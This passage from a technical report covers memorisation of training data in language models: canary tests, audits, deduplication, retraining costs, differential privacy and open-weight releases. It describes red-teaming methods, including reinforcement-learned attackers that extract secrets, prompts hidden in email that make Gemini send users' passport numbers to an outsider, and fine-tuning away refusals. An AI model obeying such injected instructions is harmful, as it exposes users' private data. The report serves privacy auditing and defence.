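There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the highest possible score. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits. A number that was not in the training data would rank at random, typically scoring about 1 bit, with about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 10. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains that random strings are useful because a model cannot work them out from the rest of the data, so it can only have memorised them.

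In the original experiment, the planted number ranked first. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely under the model. Greedy decoding would have missed the planted number, because it began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0. Testers can therefore use exposure to detect memorisation that they would miss by reading outputs. For a large set of candidates, they can estimate the rank from a random sample.

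Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email. They planted random phrases between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest phrases showed no sign of memorisation. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, too low for their extraction method to recover the phrase. A developer can use such results to estimate how often a private phrase can occur before the model starts to memorise it.

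Nobody can plant a canary in a model that has finished training. The developer can train a second model the same way with canaries added, as the health-records audit did, but the audit's researchers acknowledge that this does not directly measure the original model. A developer with access to the original model's probabilities could instead use them to rank a real phone number from the training data against random numbers with the same area code.

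The health-records audit also tested whether its method would detect memorisation where it was certain to exist, using a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, compared with 228,508 for the full model. Without a check like this, a clean result may only mean that the test doesn't work. Even a sound canary test covers only strings like the planted ones, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their canary results are not a privacy guarantee.

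### Using one model to test another

Writing probes by hand is slow, so researchers have used language models to write them. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one model wrote half a million conversation-starting questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights. The researchers searched the chatbot's replies for runs of 13 words from the training data and found them in 1,709 replies, about one in 290. In 821 of those replies, the copied words occurred only once in the training data.

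They then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave 2,790 different numbers, but only 479 of them were in its training data, and these included about 200 helplines. In another test, it gave 825 different US Social Security numbers. Of these, 32 were in the training data, and all but one of the 32 looked fake. Counting every number as a leak would have greatly exaggerated the problem. But 72 of the phone numbers occurred exactly once in the training data, and some of those were real mobile numbers.

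Perez and colleagues also trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for provoking offensive replies. The chatbot's rate of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the questioning model had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. An automated tester that repeats one kind of question can produce thousands of failures and still leave most of the model's behaviour untested.

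*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by using reinforcement learning to find privacy leaks. Its attacking model gets a higher reward the more closely the target's answer resembles a chosen secret, so it can learn from partial success. It also gets a bonus for a prompt that differs from those that have already worked. For training data, it first searches for passages that the target is most likely to leak, then tries to extract as much of them as possible. Nie and colleagues report that it extracted more training data than fixed, rule-based attacks. However, the reward depends on a list of known secrets, so the attacking model gets no reward for finding a secret that isn't on the list.

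Google runs similar automated tests on its own models. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system in which some models write attack prompts and others score the answers, together producing thousands of useful examples an hour. Google uses these tests to check for dangerous content and to assess tone and helpfulness, among other things. It reports a separate audit for memorised training data, which uses fixed probes.

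### What developers publish

For that audit, Google ran the standard 50-token prefix test on more than 700,000 training documents. It counted a passage as memorised if the output matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. It then ran a detector for personal data on the memorised passages and found none. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same result for the same procedure on a family of open-weight models. In Gemma 3, approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact copies would have missed nearly all the memorised passages.

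Google's detector tends to flag too much text, which makes a count of zero more convincing. But Google applied it only to passages that already counted as memorised. If a model gives somebody's phone number correctly but rewords a quarter of the text around it, the passage fails the 10% test and the detector never checks the number.

Google also sent the Gemini models 3,750 prompts meant to push them out of their normal assistant behaviour. This worked about 59% of the time on the Gemini 2.5 models, and about 0.2% of the resulting outputs matched training data. That is four or five outputs, often boilerplate code or web text. This is too few to show how the models handle rare personal data.

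The developers of the Apertus models planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some more often than others. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models' continuations resembled the real text no more than they would resemble an unrelated book, no matter how often a passage was repeated or how much of it the testers supplied. The developers credit a training method that leaves selected tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a passage in full. The testers knew exactly what to look for, so this is good evidence about long stretches of prose, but it is weaker evidence about short secrets. A ten-token phone number makes up 2% of a 500-token passage, so reproducing it correctly would hardly change the similarity score.

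In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed accounts of two audits of a model with 1.78 billion weights. In the first, they used 1,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 that began with training text, and compared the outputs with 141 million training documents. Outputs from the prompts with training text shared passages of 50 tokens or more with 847 documents, which the report gives as between 0.00022% and 0.015% of documents, depending on the source. These percentages are tiny partly because they count every document in the collection, while the prompts used only 2,000 openings from it. The figures can't be converted into a leak rate per prompt, because one output can match many duplicate documents.

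The second audit is easier to interpret. The testers gave the model 136.6 million openings of 64 tokens each, and it reproduced the next 64 tokens exactly in 5,562 cases, or 0.0041%. Only 62 of these contained coherent or expressive writing, and the reviewers found no serious copyright problem. However, the testers used only greedy decoding, and the reviewers were looking for copyright problems, not personal data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues accept that longer openings, adaptive prompts or other ways of sampling might extract more. They audited only the first version of the model, which they have since trained further and released as version 1.5.

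### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose that a tester sends N independent probes and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate per probe is r, the chance of this happening is

(1 − r)ᴺ

The tester wants the highest value of r that is still plausible. By convention, that is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

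N × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/N

If N probes produce no leaks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate for such probes is below about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With 30,000 clean probes, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.01%. If a popular product answers ten million similar queries a day, the audit is compatible with up to 1,000 leaks a day, although the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would require 30 million clean probes.

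The same rule applies to Google's 700,000 documents. If they were a random sample, fewer than about four documents in a million would yield personal data under the same test. In a training set of a billion documents, that could still be about 4,000.

The calculation assumes that the probes are independent. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 outputs but tests only 300 prompts. If none of them leaks, up to 1% of all such prompts might still leak. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every leak. If the matching software misses half of them, the limit doubles, to 2,000 leaks a day in the example.

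A more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in a million makes a model reveal a certain phone number half the time, and no other prompt does. A random set of 30,000 probes will come back clean about 98.5% of the time, and the rule of three will then correctly give a low leak rate for ordinary use. But an attacker who finds the right prompt can keep using it, and will get the number in two attempts on average. Perez and colleagues note that a clean run of their own method is evidence of low risk only for the kind of prompts tested.

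A model can also resist one method of attack but not another. Google used three automated methods to search for instructions that, when hidden in an email, would make Gemini send passport numbers from a user's conversation to an outsider. The numbers were invented and were in the conversation, not in the model's weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted two of the methods better than the older 1.5 Flash had, but the third succeeded 98.4% of the time, about 16 percentage points more than against 1.5 Flash. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks, after which one method succeeded against 2.5 Flash in only 4.2% of cases and another in 53.6%.

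### Checking that a fix works

After an audit finds leaks, the developer applies a fix and runs the same probes again. A clean result may be luck. If a probe brings out a phone number in 1% of tries, a single try will be clean 99% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The developer needs about 300 clean tries to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen below 1%, and should run the same number on the old model for comparison.

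Even a real improvement may apply only to the prompts the developer tested. To check, the developer can set aside some of the leaks before starting on the fix. Suppose an audit finds 200 phone numbers and several prompt wordings that extract each one. The developer builds the fix using 100 of the numbers and half of the wordings, then tests it on all of them. If the original prompts no longer extract the numbers, the held-out prompts show how well the fix works on other numbers and wordings.

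| Same numbers, new wordings | New numbers, same wordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Leak | The fix covers only the tested prompts |
| Clean | Leak | The fix covers only the listed numbers, as an output filter might |
| Leak | Clean | The model has learned to refuse certain wordings |
| Clean | Clean | The fix generalises, at least to probes of this kind |

In the experiments described earlier, training a model to prefer paraphrases also worked on passages held out of training, but preference training on hospital records was much less effective once testers supplied the first letter of each name.

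Held-out probes must differ enough from the ones used for the fix. If the test set contains a near-duplicate of a training prompt, the fix will seem to generalise when it doesn't. When Nie and colleagues tested their method on system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation, they grouped similar prompts and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. This gave them 88 prompts for training and 58 for testing.

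A developer who keeps adjusting a fix until the held-out probes find no leaks has in effect used those probes to build it, and needs new ones. Google tries to prevent this by having a separate team run the tests that inform its release decisions. That team shares its general findings with the model's developers, but not the individual prompts. The number of held-out probes matters too. By the rule of three, 100 clean results show only that the leak rate for such probes is probably below 3%.

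## What does retraining on cleaned data remove, and what does it cost?

Retraining from scratch removes everything the deleted data contributed to a model, which no edit to the weights reliably does. But it removes only what the developer finds and deletes. In two experiments, researchers deleted exact copies of memorised passages and trained new models without them. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages in one experiment and 74% in the other. A new training run for a model with 70 billion weights costs about $13 million in computing at late-2026 prices.

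### Cleaning the data

If someone asks a developer to delete their phone number, the developer first has to find every copy in the training data. One page may give the number as 020 7946 0123 and another as (020) 79460123, so the search should ignore spaces and punctuation. That search will still miss a page that spells the number out in words.

The developer then removes duplicates from the rest of the data, because models memorise repeated text most readily and nobody has a full list of the sensitive text in a web-sized corpus. This is one of the older defences. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, credit early work by Lee and colleagues with finding that duplication strongly increases memorisation. Lee's team found exact copies with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text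 that follows it, so that repeated passages sit next to each other.

Finding near-duplicates requires a different method, usually MinHash. A program splits each document into short overlapping runs of words, puts every run through a hash function and keeps the lowest result. It repeats this with a hundred or more hash functions, which gives each document a short list of numbers. If 80% of the distinct runs in two documents combined appear in both, about 80% of the numbers on their lists will match. The program can therefore compare the lists instead of the documents.

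Neither method is likely to find a phone number that appears on two otherwise unrelated pages, because the pages have too little text in common. The developer needs the direct search to find it, or a detector that recognises phone numbers by their format. The developer can then replace each number with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page.

According to *Apertus*, the team that built the Apertus models used simple patterns to find and mask email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers in its training data. The team left mathematical text and program code unmasked because the patterns raised too many false alarms there, although code is likely to contain programmers' email addresses. It also deleted text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and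 4% of those in other languages.

No detector finds everything. Suppose one misses 5% of copies, each independently of the others, and a phone number occurs 20 times. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, though, only one copy survives, and there is less than a 2% chance that more than three do. Since memorisation weakens with fewer copies, even an imperfect search can greatly reduce the risk. But these figures assume that the detector misses each copy independently, which is optimistic. A detector that doesn't recognise one way of writing the number will miss every copy written that way, and if all 20 pages copied the number from the same source, all 20 may survive.

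After removing duplicates, developers can also create new ones by training on their best documents several times. In the data for VaultGemma, a small Google model trained to protect privacy, a single document could appear up to seven times, according to *VaultGemma* (2025), so one copy missed in cleaning could also appear that often.

After cleaning the data, the developer trains a new model from random starting weights, repeats the instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning, and tests for leaks again. The final test has to come after all training is finished, because later training can make a model output text it was trained on earlier. Borkar and colleagues found email addresses that a model did not output soon after training on them, but did output after further training on similar text. When they removed the later text containing matching names, the model no longer output 167 of 177 such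 addresses.

### Why deleted text can come back

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested deletion by retraining models from scratch. They first trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these passages from the data, trained a new model and repeated the test.

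When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. They then tried stricter filters that deleted any 50-token stretch of training text sharing even a short run of tokens with a listed passage. When that run was five tokens, the models completed about 1% of the passages. For the 1.6-billion-weight model, this cut the number of completed passages from roughly 60,000 to 1,500.

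Most of the difference comes from near-duplicates. If two copies of a notice differ only in the date, a search for the full text of one will miss the other, and a model can learn nearly all the text from the copy that remains. A model can also piece a passage together from shorter quotations. The researchers checked a few of the surviving passages at random and found a near-duplicate of each in the training data.

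Other passages survived because they were predictable. A model that has learned Roman numerals can continue a list of them without having seen that list. Such passages made up a larger share of the survivors under the strict filter, and models trained on other data could often complete them too. Completing them reveals nothing about the deleted text, so the 40% should not be read as the failure rate of retraining. The near-duplicates are a real failure, but they survived because the search missed them, not because retraining failed.

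A five-token filter also matches many harmless documents, because they contain common runs such as "at the end of the". A developer with one patient record to delete can check every partial match, but with 150,000 passages on the list this would be impractical, and the filter would delete a lot of useful text.

In a second experiment, the model could complete a higher share of memorised passages after exact copies were deleted. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model had memorised. The new model completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, though the appendix says only "above 60%". Many of the passages were software licences and stock website text, which exist in many slightly different versions. A phone number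 that appears on three pages should be much easier to remove.

A filter that removes matching runs of text is not completely safe at any run length. Liu and colleagues produced up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text that the models could not have seen, replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original. They designed this data to defeat the filter, and an ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain anything like it.

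A milder version of the problem affected Apertus. Its training method leaves some tokens out of the loss, based on the 50 tokens before each one. An extra line break changes which tokens are left out, so the model can learn from one copy of a text the tokens it skipped in another. The developers tested 10,672 passages from old books, and the models closely reproduced 22 of them. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that appear across the web in different layouts.

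### When deletion exposes other data

Deleting some people's data from a training set can make other people's data easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) described this effect in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using models that classify small photographs. They measured how vulnerable each of 50,000 pictures was to membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. To do this, they trained many thousands of models on random halves of the set. The most vulnerable pictures were mostly unusual or wrongly labelled, and the researchers deleted the 5,000 most vulnerable.

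Before the deletion, the attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 pictures from outside the training set. If the other 45,000 pictures had stayed as safe as before, deletion would have reduced the 1.5% to 0.1%, a 15-fold improvement. After retraining, the figure was 0.6%, which the researchers describe as a twofold improvement. Deleting 5,000 pictures at random made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that some fairly ordinary pictures became outliers once the more extreme ones were gone.

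These were image models, and detecting that a picture was in the training data is much easier than extracting it. Borkar and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on encyclopedia articles with real email addresses inserted, each only once. They then ran 25,000 prompts and noted every training address in the output. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the base model again on what remained, and ran the same prompts.

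The prompts stopped producing the deleted addresses but produced new ones instead. It took four rounds of deletion before they produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because models fine-tuned afresh without any deletion revealed fewer addresses. The newly exposed addresses already had relatively high probabilities in the first model, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

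Borkar and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, on a small model, so their experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be if somebody retrained a large model from scratch. They also used fixed prompts and greedy decoding, and acknowledge that other prompts or random sampling might have produced more addresses after the fourth round.

Deleting only the addresses that an audit has extracted leaves the next most vulnerable ones in the data. If the model doesn't need any email addresses, the developer can mask them all, leaving none to extract. A company that must honour individual requests has less choice, and should test the retrained model for the addresses of people who did not ask for deletion.

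Developers who retrain a model often add newer text, which can also make the old data easier to extract. Using random sampling, Borkar and colleagues extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of their collection and 283 from one trained on all of it. Some of the increase came from addresses already in the smaller set. In their worst case, extraction of existing addresses rose more than sevenfold.

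### What a full training run costs

Researchers estimate the computation for training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

To predict one token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

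6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In practice, a graphics processor (GPU) can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) assumes that speed per GPU, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured between 3.8 and 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on two small models.

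An H100, a widely used GPU, rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the run would cost about $13 million. The estimate depends on which measure of price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, which would put the cost between about $12 million and $15 million.

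By the same rule, one unlearning pass over 10 million tokens takes about three GPU-hours for the same model and costs about $9. Unlearning methods usually need several passes, along with some additional text to preserve the model's other abilities. Ten passes, each with an equal amount of this additional text, would still cost less than $200.

The table applies the $2.95 price to these calculations and to several real training runs. The real runs used a different GPU of the same generation, so the costs are approximate.

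| Job | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One unlearning pass, 70 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 3 | $9 |
| Full training, 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 790 | $2,300 |
| Full training, 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 6,300 | $19,000 |
| Full training, 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens (by the rule) | 4.4 million | $13 million |
| Full training of Apertus, same size (as reported) | 6 million | $18 million |

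The two small runs come from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Each took less than two days, so retraining may be the simplest remedy for a model of that size. Costs rise quickly with model size because larger models usually train on more data too. Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the tokens would cost a hundred times as much, or about $1.3 billion.

Apertus took more GPU-hours than the rule predicts because real training rarely keeps every processor fully busy. The run used up to 4,096 GPUs, and even if all of them had worked throughout, 6 million GPU-hours would have taken about two months. A project also needs computing for experiments, tests and failed attempts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the next version of the models, reports that the project received 9 million GPU-hours, while the recorded training runs used about 2 million. A developer who repeats a known recipe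 on cleaned data should need fewer experiments, but must repeat the tests because the new model will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the deleted data.

Repeating the later stages adds little to the computing bill. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training project that took about 250,000 GPU-hours, of which fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000, or 1.6%. Paying staff to recheck the model's safety and usefulness may well cost more than the computing for those stages.

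The old model usually stays in use while the new one trains, so the developer needs a filter or some other temporary protection. Deletion requests keep arriving, so the developer may need to retrain repeatedly. Retraining a 70-billion-weight model every three months would cost about $52 million a year in computing. If each run took three months, an average request would wait six weeks for the next run to start and three months for it to finish. The expense may also affect what the law requires, because some legal duties depend on whether the cost of meeting them is disproportionate.

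### Repeating only part of the training

If the sensitive data entered the model during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only that stage. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 25,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, in three passes. Repeating the fine-tuning without one patient's letters takes about two and a half GPU-hours and costs less than $10. This removes everything those letters contributed, as surely as full retraining would, but it does not remove text the base model had already memorised.

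The hospital can also use the second attempt to reduce memorisation of the remaining letters. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with between 1.4 and 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples at a time. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, often before the models reached their best performance on the task. Models usually began to reproduce runs of four to six tokens from an example before they could repeat it exactly. Stopping training when the average score for these partial matches reached a set level reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Adding a penalty for such matches to the loss reduced memorisation by up to 40%.

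For data from pretraining, a developer can restart from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the checkpoint was saved before the model was trained on the sensitive text, the developer needs to repeat only the rest of the run on cleaned data. This requires a record of what data the model was trained on and when.

How much training must be repeated depends on when the text first appeared. The Apertus developers trained in five stages and added some sources, including a cleaned copy of Wikipedia, only in the last 1.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Removing text that occurs only in those sources would mean repeating the last tenth of the run, which would cost about $1.3 million. Text seen this late in training is also the most likely to stay extractable, judging by Wei and colleagues' experiments with planted passages.

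Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the text first appears saves much less training when copies are scattered across the web. If k copies fall at random points in the run, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the training. A restart therefore saves half the run on average for one copy, but only about 5% for 20 copies, and the developer has to repeat the other 95%.

Training the finished model further on clean data cannot replace retraining from scratch, because the finished model has already learned from the sensitive text. Further training can also take a lot of compute. For Apertus 1.5, further pretraining of the 70-billion-weight model took 1.5 million GPU-hours, a quarter of what the original run used.

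Sharded training prepares for later deletions. In the best-known design, SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer divides the data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain the whole system. Saving checkpoints while training each model reduces the computation further.

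Duplicates weaken this method too. If k copies fall at random into S shards, the average share of shards that the developer has to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

If the training data is split at random into 20 shards, deleting a document that appears once affects 5% of the shards, while deleting one that appears 20 times affects 64% on average. A batch of 100 deletion requests, each for a different document that appears once, would affect more than 99% on average. The developer can put near-duplicates in the same shard, but cannot know in advance who will ask for deletion.

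Sharding is also a poor fit for large language models. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so it may be less capable than one trained on all of it, and the developer has to run all 20 models to produce each token.

### Retraining with differential privacy

A developer who has to retrain anyway can use differential privacy, with its capped and noisy updates, to limit the influence of sensitive text that the cleaning missed. Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the resulting guarantee. For any outcome, such as a model giving a certain phone number in answer to a certain prompt,

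chance with the example in the data ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, is a public example of a language model pretrained entirely in this way. It has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, with each sequence of 1,024 tokens counted as one "example". Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in the training data can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose a model that never saw a phone number would guess its last four digits correctly once in 10,000 attempts. If the number appeared in one training sequence, the chance could rise to at most about 7.4 in 10,000.

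The guarantee weakens quickly if the number occurs in several sequences, because ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences.

| Sequences containing the number | Largest possible increase | Highest chance of a correct answer per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 times | 0.5% |
| 3 | 403 times | 4% |
| 4 | 2,981 times | 30% |
| 5 | 22,026 times | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and the true chances may be far lower. But duplicates still need to be removed when a model is trained with differential privacy. According to its developers, VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples, and their sampling could repeat a document up to seven times.

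The VaultGemma team also ran the 50-token prefix test on about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate matches. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the match rate is about three passages in a million. Earlier and later Gemma models trained without differential privacy all showed some memorisation, although *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says Gemma 3 memorised much less than the models before it. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and methods, so Gemma 3's newer methods cannot explain its result.

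The protection took a lot of computation. Averaging over many examples reduces the damage from the noise, so each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about 220,000 GPU-hours by the usual rule of thumb, for a model with only 1 billion weights.

Differential privacy also reduced the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

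| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers describe it as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest in general knowledge, as one would expect, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from text that occurs only a few times, whether that text contains a fact about chemistry or about a patient.

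In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that differentially private models often state false facts instead of leaving out what they have not learned. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles from a title and used an automated checker to compare each claim with the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it predates the articles and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. The researchers suggest that the noise added during private training moves probability from the right token to many wrong ones.

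They also trained a small model on invented facts to see how often a fact had to appear before the model learned it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, a much weaker guarantee than VaultGemma's, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts at any frequency they tested.

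Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes far less compute and harms the model less than using it throughout training. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on new science articles, 53.5% of its claims were correct with differential privacy at ε = 8, compared with 56.1% without it. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and *VaultGemma* warns that the base model may already have memorised personal data that private fine-tuning will not erase.

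## Which remedies still work once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, the only dependable protection for memorised data is what the developer did before release. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter, train away its refusals and keep the old version after a corrected one comes out.

### What a developer can enforce

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The table compares four forms of release. "Weights under licence" means people must accept the developer's terms before downloading the model.

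| Form of release | Who can switch off the output filter | Who can undo a refusal | Who can keep an old version | What the developer can still enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Developer | Users who find a prompt that gets past it | Developer | Filters, updates, account bans, withdrawal |
| Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | Developer | Also customers, by further training | Developer, who also stores the customers' versions | The same, plus checks on customers' training data and models |
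| Weights under licence | Any licensee | Any licensee, by further training | Any licensee | The licence terms, against people it can identify |
| Freely downloadable weights | Anyone | Anyone, by further training | Anyone | Almost nothing, though websites may agree to remove copies |

If a customer fine-tuned a hosted model before the developer corrected it, the customer's version still contains the memorised text. The developer then has to retire that version or ask the customer to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model.

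A licence gives the developer legal rights but doesn't limit what a licensee can technically do. It works best with a few known recipients, because the developer has to find out about a breach before it can act. It also may not bind people who get the model from someone else. The Swiss model Apertus has a permissive open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and a separate use policy that people must accept before downloading it. In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, one commenter argued that anyone who receives an unmodified copy under Apache 2.0 need not accept the policy, though this is a personal reading and not a court ruling. Some people pass on the policy voluntarily, as andreasmartin did when publishing an altered version, *Apertus 1.5 8B (text-only conversion)*.

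Once anyone can download the weights, the developer usually can't see how people use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can easily disable safety tools released alongside the weights, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some developers try to embed a "fingerprint" in the weights so that they can recognise altered versions later. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a reliable fingerprint would only show where a model came from, and would not remove memorised data such as a phone number.

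### Why a corrected version helps only partly

The developer of a hosted model can replace it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An open-weight model can also have a very large number of copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

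A person whose phone number a model has memorised cannot control whether the model's users update to a corrected version. Suppose copies of the model answer ten million queries a day and disclose a private number in one of every 100,000 answers, or 100 times a day. If the users behind 90% of the queries switch to a version that never discloses private numbers, ten disclosures a day remain. But someone looking for a particular number can use an old copy and is as likely to find it as before.

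A corrected version can even help someone who kept the old weights find the removed data, because they can give both versions the same prompt and compare the probabilities. If the old model gives a certain number a probability of 10% and the new one gives it 0.01%, the thousandfold drop suggests that the developer tried to remove it. The comparison works best after a small edit to the weights, which leaves most other predictions unchanged. It works less well for two models trained separately from scratch, because they will differ in many other ways.

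Versions of the model that other people have fine-tuned or compressed still contain much of the memorised text. Compression can also bring back text that an unlearning method had seemed to remove, so a corrected model may leak again after a user shrinks it to run on a smaller computer.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, is less well understood. Xiong and colleagues think memorised text could pass from the larger model to the small one, but found no formal analysis of this. The small model could learn a phone number that appears in the larger model's output, so a developer should check that output before training on it.

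Anyone who has fine-tuned the old model must repeat the work on the corrected one, then test the result again. There may be several such steps between the developer and the final user. Suppose that a company turns an open model into a medical assistant, a second company compresses it, and a hospital installs the compressed version. If each has an 80% chance of adopting a correction that reaches it, the chance that the hospital ends up with the corrected model is

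0.8³ ≈ 51%

### Apertus: cleaning the data first

Developers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) cleaned the data for their Apertus model before training began. *Apertus* explains that they did this because anyone can reverse an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. They left defence against prompts designed to get round refusals to the people who run the model.

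Apertus's developers masked some kinds of personal data and removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. They checked for opt-outs among the million English-language domains and the million other domains that contributed the most text. If they could not find a site's opt-out file, they treated its text as usable. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), they used the same January 2025 opt-out list for Apertus 1.5, although its newest training data dates from April 2026. The list therefore misses sites that opted out after January 2025.

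To limit memorisation, they also left some tokens out of the loss, a method called Goldfish loss. On average it skips one token in 50. The Swiss National AI Institute says that this "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens, but the arithmetic does not support such a firm claim. If each token has an independent 1-in-50 chance of being left out, the chance that a run of n tokens has no gap is

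(1 − 1/50)ⁿ

| Length of the text | Chance that it has no gap |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 82% |
| 50 tokens | 36% |
| 100 tokens | 13% |
| 200 tokens | 2% |

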